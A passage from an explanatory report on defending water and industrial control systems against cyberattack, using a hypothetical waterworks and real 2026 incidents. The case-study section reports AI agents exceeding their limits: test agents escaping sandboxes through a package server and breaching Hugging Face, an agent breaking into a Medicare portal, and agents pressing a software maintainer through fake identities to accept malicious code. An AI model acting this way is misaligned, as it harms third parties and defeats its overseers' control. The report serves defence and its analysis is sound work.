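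A small pump may be inadequate in bad conditions. On a summer day with 30% more water to treat, Alder Valley's pump could raise the level to only 1.8, which might be too little after heavy rain. The utility could keep a second pump, disconnected and locked away, for such days.

The small pump also doesn't limit the dose by itself, because the chlorine level depends on the flow of water as well:

chlorine level = chlorine added per hour ÷ water treated per hour

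If an attacker cut the water flow to a tenth while the small pump ran at full speed, the chlorine level would be 24. Alder Valley therefore needs something that stops the chlorine when the water slows.

### Hard-wired interlocks

An interlock keeps a machine from running unless a condition is met. In a hard-wired interlock, the condition opens or closes an electrical circuit directly, with no program in between. Alder Valley could run the dosing pump's power through a flow switch in the water pipe that closes only above 500,000 litres an hour. Below that flow, the pump has no power, whatever the PLC commands. The small pump can then sustain a level of at most 2 kg in 500,000 litres, or 4 milligrams per litre.

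CDC asks for a similar arrangement for fluoride: the dosing pump should get power only while the main water pump is running. It also says the dosing pump should not be able to plug into an ordinary live socket, and suggests a special plug that fits only the protected socket. Otherwise, someone tired of interruptions could bypass the interlock with an extension lead.

The wiring from a safety switch has to go all the way to the motor. Slides on water utility emergencies from the public works association APWA suggest protecting water mains with a pressure switch after each pump, wired to the pump's controller. If that controller is a PLC, an attacker who has rewritten its program can make it ignore the switch. Control Global's *Not solving the right problem* lists process sensors among the parts of a waterworks that depend on electronic communication. An attacker can also change the flow switch's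 threshold if engineers can change it from the control room.

Alder Valley's interlock also gives an attacker a new way to send out untreated water, by halving the flow so that the switch cuts off the chlorine. The switch must therefore also close the plant's outlet.

### Switches beside the machine

A hand-off-auto switch has three positions. In "auto" the PLC runs the pump, in "off" the pump can't run, and in "hand" it runs without the PLC. West Yost, an engineering consultancy, includes these switches in its designs for waterworks that must keep operating after an attacker has taken over the SCADA system. If the switch physically opens the motor's circuit, nobody can restart the pump remotely. In one run in Booz Allen's laboratory, a local setting blocked a remote motor start. A switch that only sends a signal to the software gives much less protection, as is also true of a PLC's key switch.

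The "hand" position needs its own precautions, because a poorly designed one bypasses the interlocks as well as the PLC. A timer can switch the pump off after an hour in "hand", in case the operator forgets it. After a safety shutdown, the pump should restart only from a button at the plant, so that an attacker can't undo the shutdown remotely.

### Safety instrumented systems and Triton

Some dangers depend on several measurements at once, so a single switch cannot guard against them. A refinery may be safe at a given temperature with one combination of pressure and flow, and unsafe with another. Such plants use a safety instrumented system, a separate controller whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when limits are exceeded. It should have its own sensors and valves. At Alder Valley, such a system could read a second chlorine analyser and close the outlet if the level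 went above 4 or below 0.3.

Engineers load a safety controller's program from a computer, so the controller is the one layer in the table that attackers can usually alter with a message, as they did in the Triton attack of 2017. Hart Energy says earlier reports had identified the target, a refinery, as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. The security firm FireEye found that the attacker had gained remote access to the workstation used to program the safety controllers, according to CircleID (2017).

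The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed malware to disable a refinery's safety system while the plant appeared to be running normally, which could have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. FireEye reported that a shutdown led the owner to investigate. The refinery escaped damage because the attackers made a mistake and because the safety controller, when it failed, stopped the plant.

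According to a Dragos report described in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the attackers could reach the safety controllers because the refinery had connected them to its operations network, against standard practice. The connection removed the independence that the safety system was meant to have. Suppose a control system drives a process into danger once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one such occasion in a hundred. By chance, both would fail together about once in a thousand years. An attacker who can reach both systems can make them fail together by disabling the safety system first and then causing the danger.

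If the control system and the safety system are on separate networks, an attacker has to break into both. As US officials pointed out in an analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, disabling a safety system doesn't make a process that is working correctly misbehave, but it could be very damaging in combination with an attack on the process itself. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, told customers to keep safety controllers on an isolated network and never to connect the computers used to program them to any other network.

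Triton took a lot of preparation. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* concluded that the attackers must have had a unit to study and that the attack would not scale to many plants. AI probably lowers this barrier, although an attacker would still want real equipment to test on. FireEye later found the same group in a second critical facility.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory spent years finding and fixing flaws in energy systems before concluding that nobody could fix them all. In 2016 they began developing a different approach, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). A team identifies the outcomes the organisation could not bear, traces what an attacker would need to cause them, and changes the plant so that digital access is no longer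 enough to cause them.

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) assumes that the attacker already controls the network and has every credential, physical access, expert knowledge of the process and all the necessary tools. The CCE method therefore works however quickly or often an AI attacker gains this access, as does blocking an attack close to its target.

At Alder Valley, the team would first agree on a threshold, such as any event that makes people ill or leaves the town without water for a day. It would then list the events that could cross it, drop those that no computer could cause, and score the rest. The laboratory's scale gives 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on criteria such as safety, duration, the area affected and cost. An overdose would get 5 for safety. The team would not list the theft of the billing database, because it could not cross the threshold.

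The team would then map everything the overdose depends on and look for what the laboratory calls "unverified trust", such as the PLC's reliance on one analyser. Next, it would plan the attack as the attacker would, including where he would have to be and what he would have to find out. To cause an overdose, he would need to control the dosing PLC and know the pump's capacity and the amount of chlorine in the tank. The utility can monitor the files that hold those facts, because someone who opens them without a reason may be preparing an attack.

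In the last phase, the team looks for "protections", the laboratory's term for changes that make the outcome impossible to cause by digital means. In its example, a separate float switch stops an attacker from overfilling a storage tank by cutting the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. Alder Valley's small pump and flow switch would likewise prevent a large overdose. The laboratory calls measures that help staff detect, contain or recover from an attack "mitigations". It recommends them where a protection is impossible or undesirable, or as a second line of defence.

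The approach can save a lot of effort. Oberhaus describes a gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut off fuel to power stations. The analysis narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital systems. The laboratory has carried out more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military sites. However, this is the laboratory's own account of its method, and it counts projects rather than attacks prevented. The case for the protections rests on the engineering, which anyone can check. The list of outcomes is the weaker point, because a team will not design against a disaster it has not thought of.

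### When stopping is the harm

Most of these devices protect people by stopping something. That suits a refinery furnace or an overfull tank, but stopping a ventilator could kill the patient, so a ventilator should fail safely by keeping the patient breathing on simple settings and sounding an alarm. An opinion article in Eurasia Review argues that each plant must base its response to a failure on its own hazard analysis. For example, a plant can withdraw remote permission to edit a controller while the local control loop keeps running.

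Too little chlorine is dangerous as well as too much, and no pump size can protect the town from an attacker who switches the dosing off. Closing the outlet keeps untreated water in the plant, and if the town's storage tanks hold 12 hours of normal use, staff have that long to restore the dosing by hand. After that, they have to choose between sending out untreated water with a warning to boil it and leaving the hospital and fire crews without water. Engineers shouldn't build that choice into a relay, because it depends on things the relay can't measure, such as whether there is a fire.

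Electricity grids have the same problem on a larger scale. Grid operators use automatic systems that cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Freeman and colleagues warn that an attacker who understands such a system can trigger the cuts, or falsify data so that operators cut customers off themselves. Engineers should therefore reserve automatic shutdowns for dangers worse than the outage they cause.

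Attackers can also exploit shutdowns that look harmless. Suppose an attacker briefly slows Alder Valley's water every three hours, the flow switch stops the plant, and staff need two hours to inspect and restart it. The plant now runs for one hour in three, and a 12-hour reserve is gone in 18 hours. An attacker with this much control could simply stop the pumps, but repeated trips look like a faulty switch. The staff might even bypass the switch to keep the town supplied, and so remove the protection the attacker wanted gone. Alder Valley should treat a second unexplained trip as a possible attack, and require two people to approve any bypass. (Running the whole service by hand is a matter for the next section.)

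### Changing an old plant

Retrofits are slow because staff can often install them only while the equipment is out of service. Retrofits can also introduce faults. A new flow switch that sticks open would cut off the chlorine even without an attack, and CDC warns that undersized pumps make the dose erratic. Freeman and colleagues therefore want a cost-benefit analysis and a review of new risks before any change.

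The cost of these protections varies widely. Giving a refinery's safety system its own network, sensors and valves is a major project. Alder Valley could fit a flow switch during a day's maintenance and choose a smaller dosing pump when the old one wears out. The utility would still need its passwords and firewalls, because an attacker in control of the SCADA system would also control the nine pump stations.

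## Disconnecting in a crisis and keeping the service running

A utility that fears an attack can disconnect its plant from every other network. This removes the attacker's network routes into the plant, but it helps the public only if the plant can keep working alone. The Australian Signals Directorate began CI Fortify, a government programme that prepares operators of critical infrastructure to do this. Its goals are that operators can isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining essential services, and can rebuild those systems completely (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025).

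CISA launched the American version, CI Fortify, on 5 May 2026. The programme isn't binding, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note to clients, *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). It asks operators to assume that telephones, the internet and vendors will be unreliable in a conflict, and that attackers will already have some access to the OT network. CISA wants operators to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, named the growing speed of AI as a primary concern behind the programme, according to The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks*.

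Planning for months is reasonable because recovery is often slow. In a survey by the SANS Institute (2025), a cyber security training organisation, almost one in five industrial incidents took more than a month to fix fully.

On 28 July 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on how to isolate a plant. ASD's ACSC led the work, with partners including the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security centres.

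### Deciding what has to keep running

The guidance has six steps. An operator identifies its vital systems, identifies its critical customers and sets a level of service for them, groups its networks by importance and trust, maps the connections, builds points where staff can cut them, and writes and tests a plan.

Vital systems are the smallest set that can deliver the essential service. Critical customers are those that other people's safety depends on, such as the hospital and the fire crews in Alder Valley. An electricity company can keep supplying a hospital while it cuts off a shopping centre. Andersen pointed out that water systems aren't designed to choose between customers, so Alder Valley needs a minimum level of service for the whole town. Suppose it settles on 12 million litres a day, instead of the usual 20 million, with safe chlorine levels and enough pressure for the fire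 hydrants. It might then need the three PLCs at the treatment plant and six of the nine pump stations, but not email, billing or the pump-failure tool.

For each connection to these systems, ASD's ACSC wants a record of who owns each end, what information passes and how long the service can run without the connection. Alder Valley could manage for months without the link that sends chlorine readings to the office, because staff can read the figures out by telephone or radio. It could manage without the link to a pump station only until the nearest storage tank ran low, unless somebody drove to the station.

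An isolation point can be as simple as a labelled cable that an operator can unplug, if the two sides are already physically separate. Isolation points are also useful inside the plant. If the utility can disconnect the dosing equipment from the pump stations, an infection in one need not stop the other. Staff should keep a paper copy of the plan, since they may lose access to the electronic one during a crisis.

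### Five stages of disconnection

The guidance illustrates a staged plan with a fictional electricity transmission company. It lists only the stages, so the effects in the table are inferred from what each connection does.

| Stage | What the attacker loses | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End remote workers' access to OT | Stolen logins and hijacked sessions from outside | Engineers have to travel, so repairs take longer |
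| 2. End remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Sessions from captured office computers | Office engineers have to work in the control room |
| 3. Cut all connections between OT and other company systems | Routes through shared servers and data links, and any channel to malicious software that runs through the office | Staff move readings, orders and updates by hand |
| 4. Cut less important links to other companies' OT | Routes through a neighbour that the attacker has broken into | Operators see less of the neighbouring grid |
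| 5. Isolate OT and vital systems completely | The remaining network routes | The company has to coordinate by voice with the body that balances the grid |

The early stages cause little disruption because the plant can run without remote logins. The later stages interrupt automatic exchanges that the company uses to operate. ASD's ACSC allows operators to move through the stages gradually, but insists that the plan end with the most vital systems fully isolated.

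At Alder Valley, the first stage would close the vendor's login, and the second would stop office staff from using the remote access server. The third would unplug the control room from the intermediate zone. The fourth would apply only if the utility had a link to a neighbouring waterworks. Complete isolation would also cut the telephone company's lines to the pump stations. The stations would then run on local controls or by hand.

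A staged plan works best while a threat is growing, before an attack begins. Managers who met to discuss each stage would have been too late to stop the 16-minute run in Booz Allen's laboratory. An intruder might also notice that remote access had closed and do the damage immediately. If there are signs of an intruder in the control room, Alder Valley should skip the first two stages and pull the cable.

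### Who may disconnect, and on what evidence

ASD's ACSC tells operators to define their own trigger for each stage in advance and link it to their incident response plan.

One way to set them is to compare the cost of a stage with the damage it would probably prevent. Let p be the chance of a serious attack on a given day, e the share of such attacks that the stage would stop, H the cost of a successful attack and C the daily cost of the stage. Disconnecting is then worthwhile if

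p × e × H > C

Suppose a successful attack on Alder Valley would cost $5 million. If ending remote access costs $500 a day and would stop half of all attacks, it is worth doing when the chance of an attack is above 0.02% a day. If complete isolation costs $100,000 a day and would stop 90% of attacks, it is worth doing only when the chance is above 2.2% a day. These numbers are invented, and no utility can estimate the chance of an attack this precisely. But the second threshold is about 110 times the first, so a general government warning might be enough to justify ending remote access but not nearly enough to justify complete isolation.

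At Alder Valley, any operator on shift should be able to close remote access, and one unexplained login or a warning about attacks on waterworks could be enough reason to do so. The duty engineer should decide whether to unplug the control room, which could require a confirmed intruder in the office or two independent alarms in the plant. Cutting the lines to the pump stations should wait, if possible, until staff are on their way there. None of these decisions should depend on a manager who may be asleep or unreachable. Reconnecting is less urgent and more dangerous, so it should require two people.

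Warnings may also fail to arrive. CISA wants operators to follow its messages and those of their sector's federal agency, which for water is the Environmental Protection Agency, and to set up backup channels for receiving both.

An operator that has no practised way to run its service while disconnected may have to choose between staying connected and stopping the service. In 2021, intruders broke into the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast. The company shut down 8,850 km of pipeline as a precaution, and according to the Australian Signals Directorate, fuel shortages lasted a week.

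### Hidden dependencies

A plant can also fail when disconnected because it relied on a service outside its own network. ASD's ACSC lists most of the services shown in the next table, and Crowell & Moring mention licence servers as an obstacle to recovery. The timings in the table are illustrative.

| Service outside the plant | What could go wrong at Alder Valley | When staff might notice |
|---|---|---|
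| Virtual machine host, a physical computer that runs several simulated ones | The SCADA server stops, because it was running on an office machine | At once |
| Name server, which turns machine names into network addresses | The SCADA server can't find the historian | Within hours |
| Login directory | The next operator can't log in | At the change of shift |
| Address server, which assigns network addresses | A workstation loses its address | After about a week |
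| Time server | Clocks drift until machines reject each other's certificates | After weeks |
| Vendor's licence server | The software for programming PLCs won't open | At the next licence check, perhaps after a month |
| Backup store | Engineers can't restore a failed controller | When one fails |

Backup power can also be a dependency. ASD's ACSC says nobody should be able to control a plant's generators or emergency batteries from a less critical network.

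AI tools are adding dependencies. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a SANS survey in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. Cutting the cloud connection removes a path for an attacker, but it also removes any AI control that relies on that connection. The fallback to ordinary automation therefore has to work before the plant disconnects.

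Testing one system alone can miss these problems, because systems often rely on each other as backups. Suppose Alder Valley's control room and pump-station network each have a name server that normally gets its answers from the office and uses the other as a backup. Engineers test the control room by disconnecting it from the office, and everything works because its name server gets answers through the pump-station network. They test the pump stations separately, with the same result. In a real attack, they disconnect both from the office, and neither name server can get answers.

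A test of the whole system would reveal this fault within hours, but would have to last a month to reveal the licence problem. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Matthew Rogers, a control systems specialist at CISA, warned that short tests can mislead: "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know." He advised operators to start small, for example by checking whether staff can reach one another by backup methods.

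Alder Valley could follow that with a discussion exercise and then disconnect everything on a quiet night, with staff at the pump stations and the cable ready to be plugged back in. To look for failures that take longer to appear, engineers could set the clock forward on a spare copy of the system.

### Running the plant by hand

An isolated plant can still have a working SCADA system. Operators may need to run the plant manually if the attacker has damaged the SCADA system or if they no longer trust it. Manual operation is harder, because staff have to read instruments and work pumps and valves without central control.

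Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports on another SANS survey, this one of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said their processes were partly capable of this, and 40% didn't know.

SANS also asked security chiefs whether their plants would keep running if attackers took over the whole IT network. All who answered said yes, with 38% expecting to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expecting to manage temporarily by hand. This doesn't strictly conflict with the 15% result, since "temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours and an isolated plant may not need manual operation. SANS cautions that fewer leaders than practitioners took part. For the same reasons, the 15% isn't an estimate of how many plants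 could keep running in isolation.

The most useful figure may be the 40% who didn't know, because a drill could give them an answer. Yet only 58% of leaders said their discussion exercises had to include plant managers and front-line staff, compared with 83% who required the IT security team.

Alder Valley's staffing shows why disconnecting for 48 hours is very different from disconnecting for three months. If each of the six essential pump stations needs a visit every four hours, and a visit takes 40 minutes with driving, the visits take 24 hours of work a day. Keeping two people at the treatment plant around the clock adds 48 hours, for a total of 72. If the utility has eight trained operators, each has to work nine hours a day with no days off. They could do this for a weekend, but a permanent rota with five eight-hour shifts a week would need 13 people. To fill the gap, the utility could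 train office staff or retired operators, or borrow people from a neighbour that isn't under attack.

Much of the necessary knowledge may also be in a few people's heads. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. Written procedures help, but their users have to practise on the real valves, some of which may not have moved for years.

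Supplies also limit how long a plant can stay isolated. Alder Valley uses 20 kg of chlorine a day at normal output and about 12 kg at minimum output. A full 600 kg tank would last about 50 days at the minimum, so three months of isolation would require at least one delivery. Other utilities may need chlorine, generator fuel and technicians at the same time, and ASD's ACSC advises operators to check in advance what priority their support contracts give them. Keeping a spare dosing PLC at the plant, with a tested copy of its program, would remove one need for outside help.

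### Intruders already inside

Disconnection doesn't remove an intruder who has already reached the operational technology (OT) network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security vendor Xage Security, says that isolation is not enough for an organisation without controls inside its network. His company sells such controls, but he is right, since CISA's own planning assumption includes an attacker with some access to the OT network.

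Isolation cuts an outside attacker off from the plant, but it doesn't stop a program the attacker left to run later. The operator must therefore be able to rebuild the plant's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate made this its second goal, partly because harmful actions can happen before isolation or be triggered after it.

Removing intruders one at a time is unreliable. US officials began trying to evict Volt Typhoon from American infrastructure after its campaign became public in 2023. Researchers still report that the group is deep inside those systems, according to The Record. CISA has said that the group breached some victims as early as 2019. The group keeps stolen credentials so that it can return.

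An intruder who stays for months can also spoil the backups. Suppose Alder Valley makes a backup on the first of each month and keeps the latest six. If someone alters the dosing program in mid-March, every backup will contain the alteration by September. The utility should therefore keep an offline copy of each approved program permanently, and test that it can restore the programs from these copies.

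Alder Valley should rebuild the engineering workstation first, using original installation files, because an infected workstation could reinfect every PLC it programs. Engineers can then restore the dosing PLC's firmware (its built-in software) and program, check both against the approved versions, and run the PLC with the dosing pump switched off to see whether it responds correctly to a range of readings. If they can't verify a controller, they should replace it. They should rebuild the SCADA server next. Staff run the affected equipment by hand throughout the rebuild.

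Practice appears to help with recovery. In a SANS survey, 46% of organisations that test their plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in them said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. But these were the organisations' own estimates, and those that test may also have more money and staff. CISA was still preparing detailed recovery guidance in September 2026, using assessments of how well operators can isolate and recover.

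### Outdated software and the return to normal

An isolated plant, like one with an air gap, falls behind on updates and is harder for outside specialists to monitor. Missing updates matter less while no network leads in, but they make any unnoticed connection more dangerous. Staff may also carry in an infection. In the SANS survey on AI threats, the share of respondents who named removable media as an entry point rose from 15% to 24% in a year. The category includes engineers' laptops and vendors' media as well as USB drives.

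Alder Valley could assign someone at the plant to read alerts, or send copies of the logs out through a data diode. It also has to confirm that the plant is actually isolated. ASD's ACSC recommends inspecting routing tables, the lists that network devices use to decide where to send traffic, for entries that could reconnect the plant.

The plant is most exposed when it reconnects with old software and passwords. Before reconnecting, staff should install the missed updates, replace every password and key that an intruder might have copied, and get evidence that the systems on the other side are clean. They can then work backwards through the stages, restoring essential links to partners first and remote access last, and watch the traffic for a few days after each step. If an unexpected connection appears, staff can trace it to a particular link much more easily than if everything had come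 back at once.

### Services that cannot fully disconnect

Some organisations can't isolate themselves completely. A service that works through the internet would stop if it disconnected, and a network spread over hundreds of kilometres may depend on telephone companies for its links. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, says operators can't isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. He thinks official advice often ignores this.

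The joint guidance partly accepts the point. It recommends encrypting links that run over other companies' networks. It also recommends that organisations that must stay online strengthen the boundary around their controls and be able to rebuild quickly. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, says that complete physical isolation at every site is not feasible for many utilities.

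Strand's objection is strongest against the demand for total isolation. An operator that can never isolate its systems completely can usually still end remote access, and each dependency it removes makes the next disconnection easier. Alder Valley may have to keep encrypted links to its most remote pump stations, but it could fit the others with float switches that start and stop the pumps based on the water level in the nearest tank. Those stations could then run without any network, and staff would have fewer sites to visit.

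## Recent intrusions and the controls that mattered

Real intrusions show which connections and permissions people had overlooked. The six cases here all became public in 2026. In three, AI agents acted outside their instructions, and in a fourth, a person used AI to attack. Nobody has publicly attributed the last two to AI, but they involved industrial equipment. For each case, the useful questions are where the attacker started, which connection and permission it used, what stopped or exposed it, and which control would have blocked its route.

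### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and went looking for the answers online. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do.

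Each agent started in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could connect to a package server, which supplied approved software and could go online to fetch new packages. Agents found flaws that let them reach other addresses through this server. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine running its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got out through the package server. Agents also left each other notes on the server, so a method or password that one discovered was soon available to the rest.

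Alder Valley would create a similar path if it gave the control room an update server that could download from the internet, instead of having staff bring in checked files.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that it need not stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

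On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the server, removed the login that all the agents had shared, and blocked the routes the agents had used, but the server could still reach the internet. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were online again through another flaw. OpenAI later removed the package server from that environment.

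On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The agents used some of these credentials to upload data that made Hugging Face's processing servers run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands in one process on those servers to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

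The reach of each stolen credential depended on its permissions. One agent got a temporary credential for a single server and could read only that server's details, because the system denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Another agent found a credential for the tool that manages access to the clusters and used it to list about 54 destinations.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code, along with least privilege and short-lived credentials. Isolating the processing servers would probably have helped most. Cancelling the 14 exposed credentials might only have delayed the agents, since anyone can open an account and upload a dataset.

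Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to pick out related warnings from the daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' last action to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The agents had first run commands at Hugging Face almost two days earlier, so the response came more than a day too late to keep them out of the other clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, including at weekends.

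Commercial AI models then refused to analyse the investigators' records of the attack, because the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face ran a downloadable model on its own computers instead, and advises other defenders to have one ready in advance.

The agents took little customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they accessed five datasets of customer content, apparently all connected with hacking tests. This is probably due more to the agents' objective than to the defences.

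The main events are well established, because the two companies' investigations matched. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its records, and OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is less certain, because OpenAI improved that system with hindsight. Staff had also received an alarm two weeks before the breach and did not stop the test.

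### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into internal files behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament.

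The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a flaw that let it send instructions to the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs, but didn't email the agency until 10 September. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

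OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister said there was no sign of a wider network compromise. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* described the portal as a standalone system, and this separation may have limited the damage. But none of these accounts covers whether the agent tried to go further.

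Stronger passwords would not have helped, because exploiting the flaw didn't require one. The agency could have retired the old portal and published the statistics as plain files on a server that held nothing else. Alder Valley would take a similar risk if it put water quality figures on a public web page that read them directly from the historian in the intermediate zone. A flaw in the page could then give anyone on the internet a foothold one firewall away from the control room.

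### AISI's own test, July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters.

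Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of bounds. That rate is unreliable even for Mythos 5, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

The most serious attempt targeted a public software project. An agent proposed a change containing malicious code and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Human authorisation stopped the agent in this case, but a single refusal is weak evidence of how often people would refuse. AISI says that in several cases the attempt was only narrowly stopped, and that this depended more on vigilance than on a technical barrier.

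On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked them sooner.

A short list of permitted websites would probably have prevented most of this. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. The incident doesn't show whether AISI's sandboxes would contain such agents, because none tried to break out.

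### The intrusion in Mexico

The attack on Monterrey's water utility, described in the first section, was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, a research company, recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials, and Dragos examined more than 350 items related to the utility. Most were attack scripts written by AI, including one of 17,000 lines. Claude also turned a basic tool for controlling compromised machines into a professional one within two days.

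Dragos's account does not make clear how the intruder first got into the office network. From there, Claude could reach the industrial gateway's login page, where it tried default passwords and others tailored to the utility. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) adds that Claude itself had recommended guessing passwords.

The intruder failed to guess the password, but the utility had little protection behind it. The guessing could not have started if ordinary office computers had been unable to reach the login page, and a hardware-bound key would have made a guessed password useless. There is no sign that the intruder entered the control systems, but the evidence was mostly his own files, so it does not prove that he stayed out. Dragos recommends monitoring inside control networks as well as at their edges. It sells such monitoring,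 but the advice is sensible for a plant protected by only one password.

### Exposed controllers and a stopped generator

The attackers who disrupted American water systems in the summer of 2026 could reach the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) directly from the internet. According to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant*, the attackers remotely changed the controllers' network addresses and set passwords on them. Several utilities could no longer see the connected equipment, and in some cases the equipment stopped. The owners could have set passwords on the controllers before the attack.

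Many people believe groups backed by Iran were responsible. The number of victims is uncertain. ITPro mentions more than a dozen states. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) refers to more than 30 community utilities in one coordinated attack, while Greig reported hundreds.

In April, the FBI and its partner agencies published an advisory on attacks against programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which they updated in July. The FBI's first recommendation is to disconnect PLCs from the public internet. The FBI also recommends tighter access control and stronger passwords.

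The British case is much less clear. Sources told The Telegraph that suspected Iranian hackers had disabled a power plant for four days in July, according to Help Net Security. The energy minister confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which ITPro describes as gas-fired. The incident had no noticeable effect on the national supply.

Nobody has published how the attackers got in. It is also unclear whether they stopped the generator themselves or the operator shut it down as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did. Any claim about which control would have prevented the outage is therefore a guess. The case shows that a plant can take days to return to service. James Griffiths, a security consultant and former adviser at GCHQ, said four days could be quick, depending on the scale of the attack.

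### What the paths had in common

The last column of this table is a judgement, since nobody has repeated any of these attacks with the control in place.

| Case | Where the attacker started | Connection and permission used | What stopped or exposed it | Control likely to have cut the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A sandbox at OpenAI | A package server with internet access, then users' exposed credentials | Hugging Face's monitoring, after the agents had spread | No internet connection for the package server; isolated processing servers at Hugging Face |
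| Medicare portal | The internet, with no login | A flaw in a public web page | OpenAI's review, weeks later | Plain files on a separate server |
| AISI's test | A test machine | Open internet access and accounts the agents created | A maintainer's refusal, then AISI's monitoring | A short list of permitted websites |
| Monterrey | The office network | A gateway's login page, but no valid password | The password | No access to that page from office computers |
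| US water systems | The internet | PLCs connected directly to it, some with default passwords or none | In several cases, operators lost sight of equipment | No internet connection for PLCs |
| UK generator | Not public | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

In all five cases with a known path, the attacker used an existing connection, usually one that somebody had set up for a good reason. Patching known flaws would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents found new ones, and attackers may not have needed a flaw to reach the exposed PLCs. Removing the connection would have stopped the intrusion in both cases.

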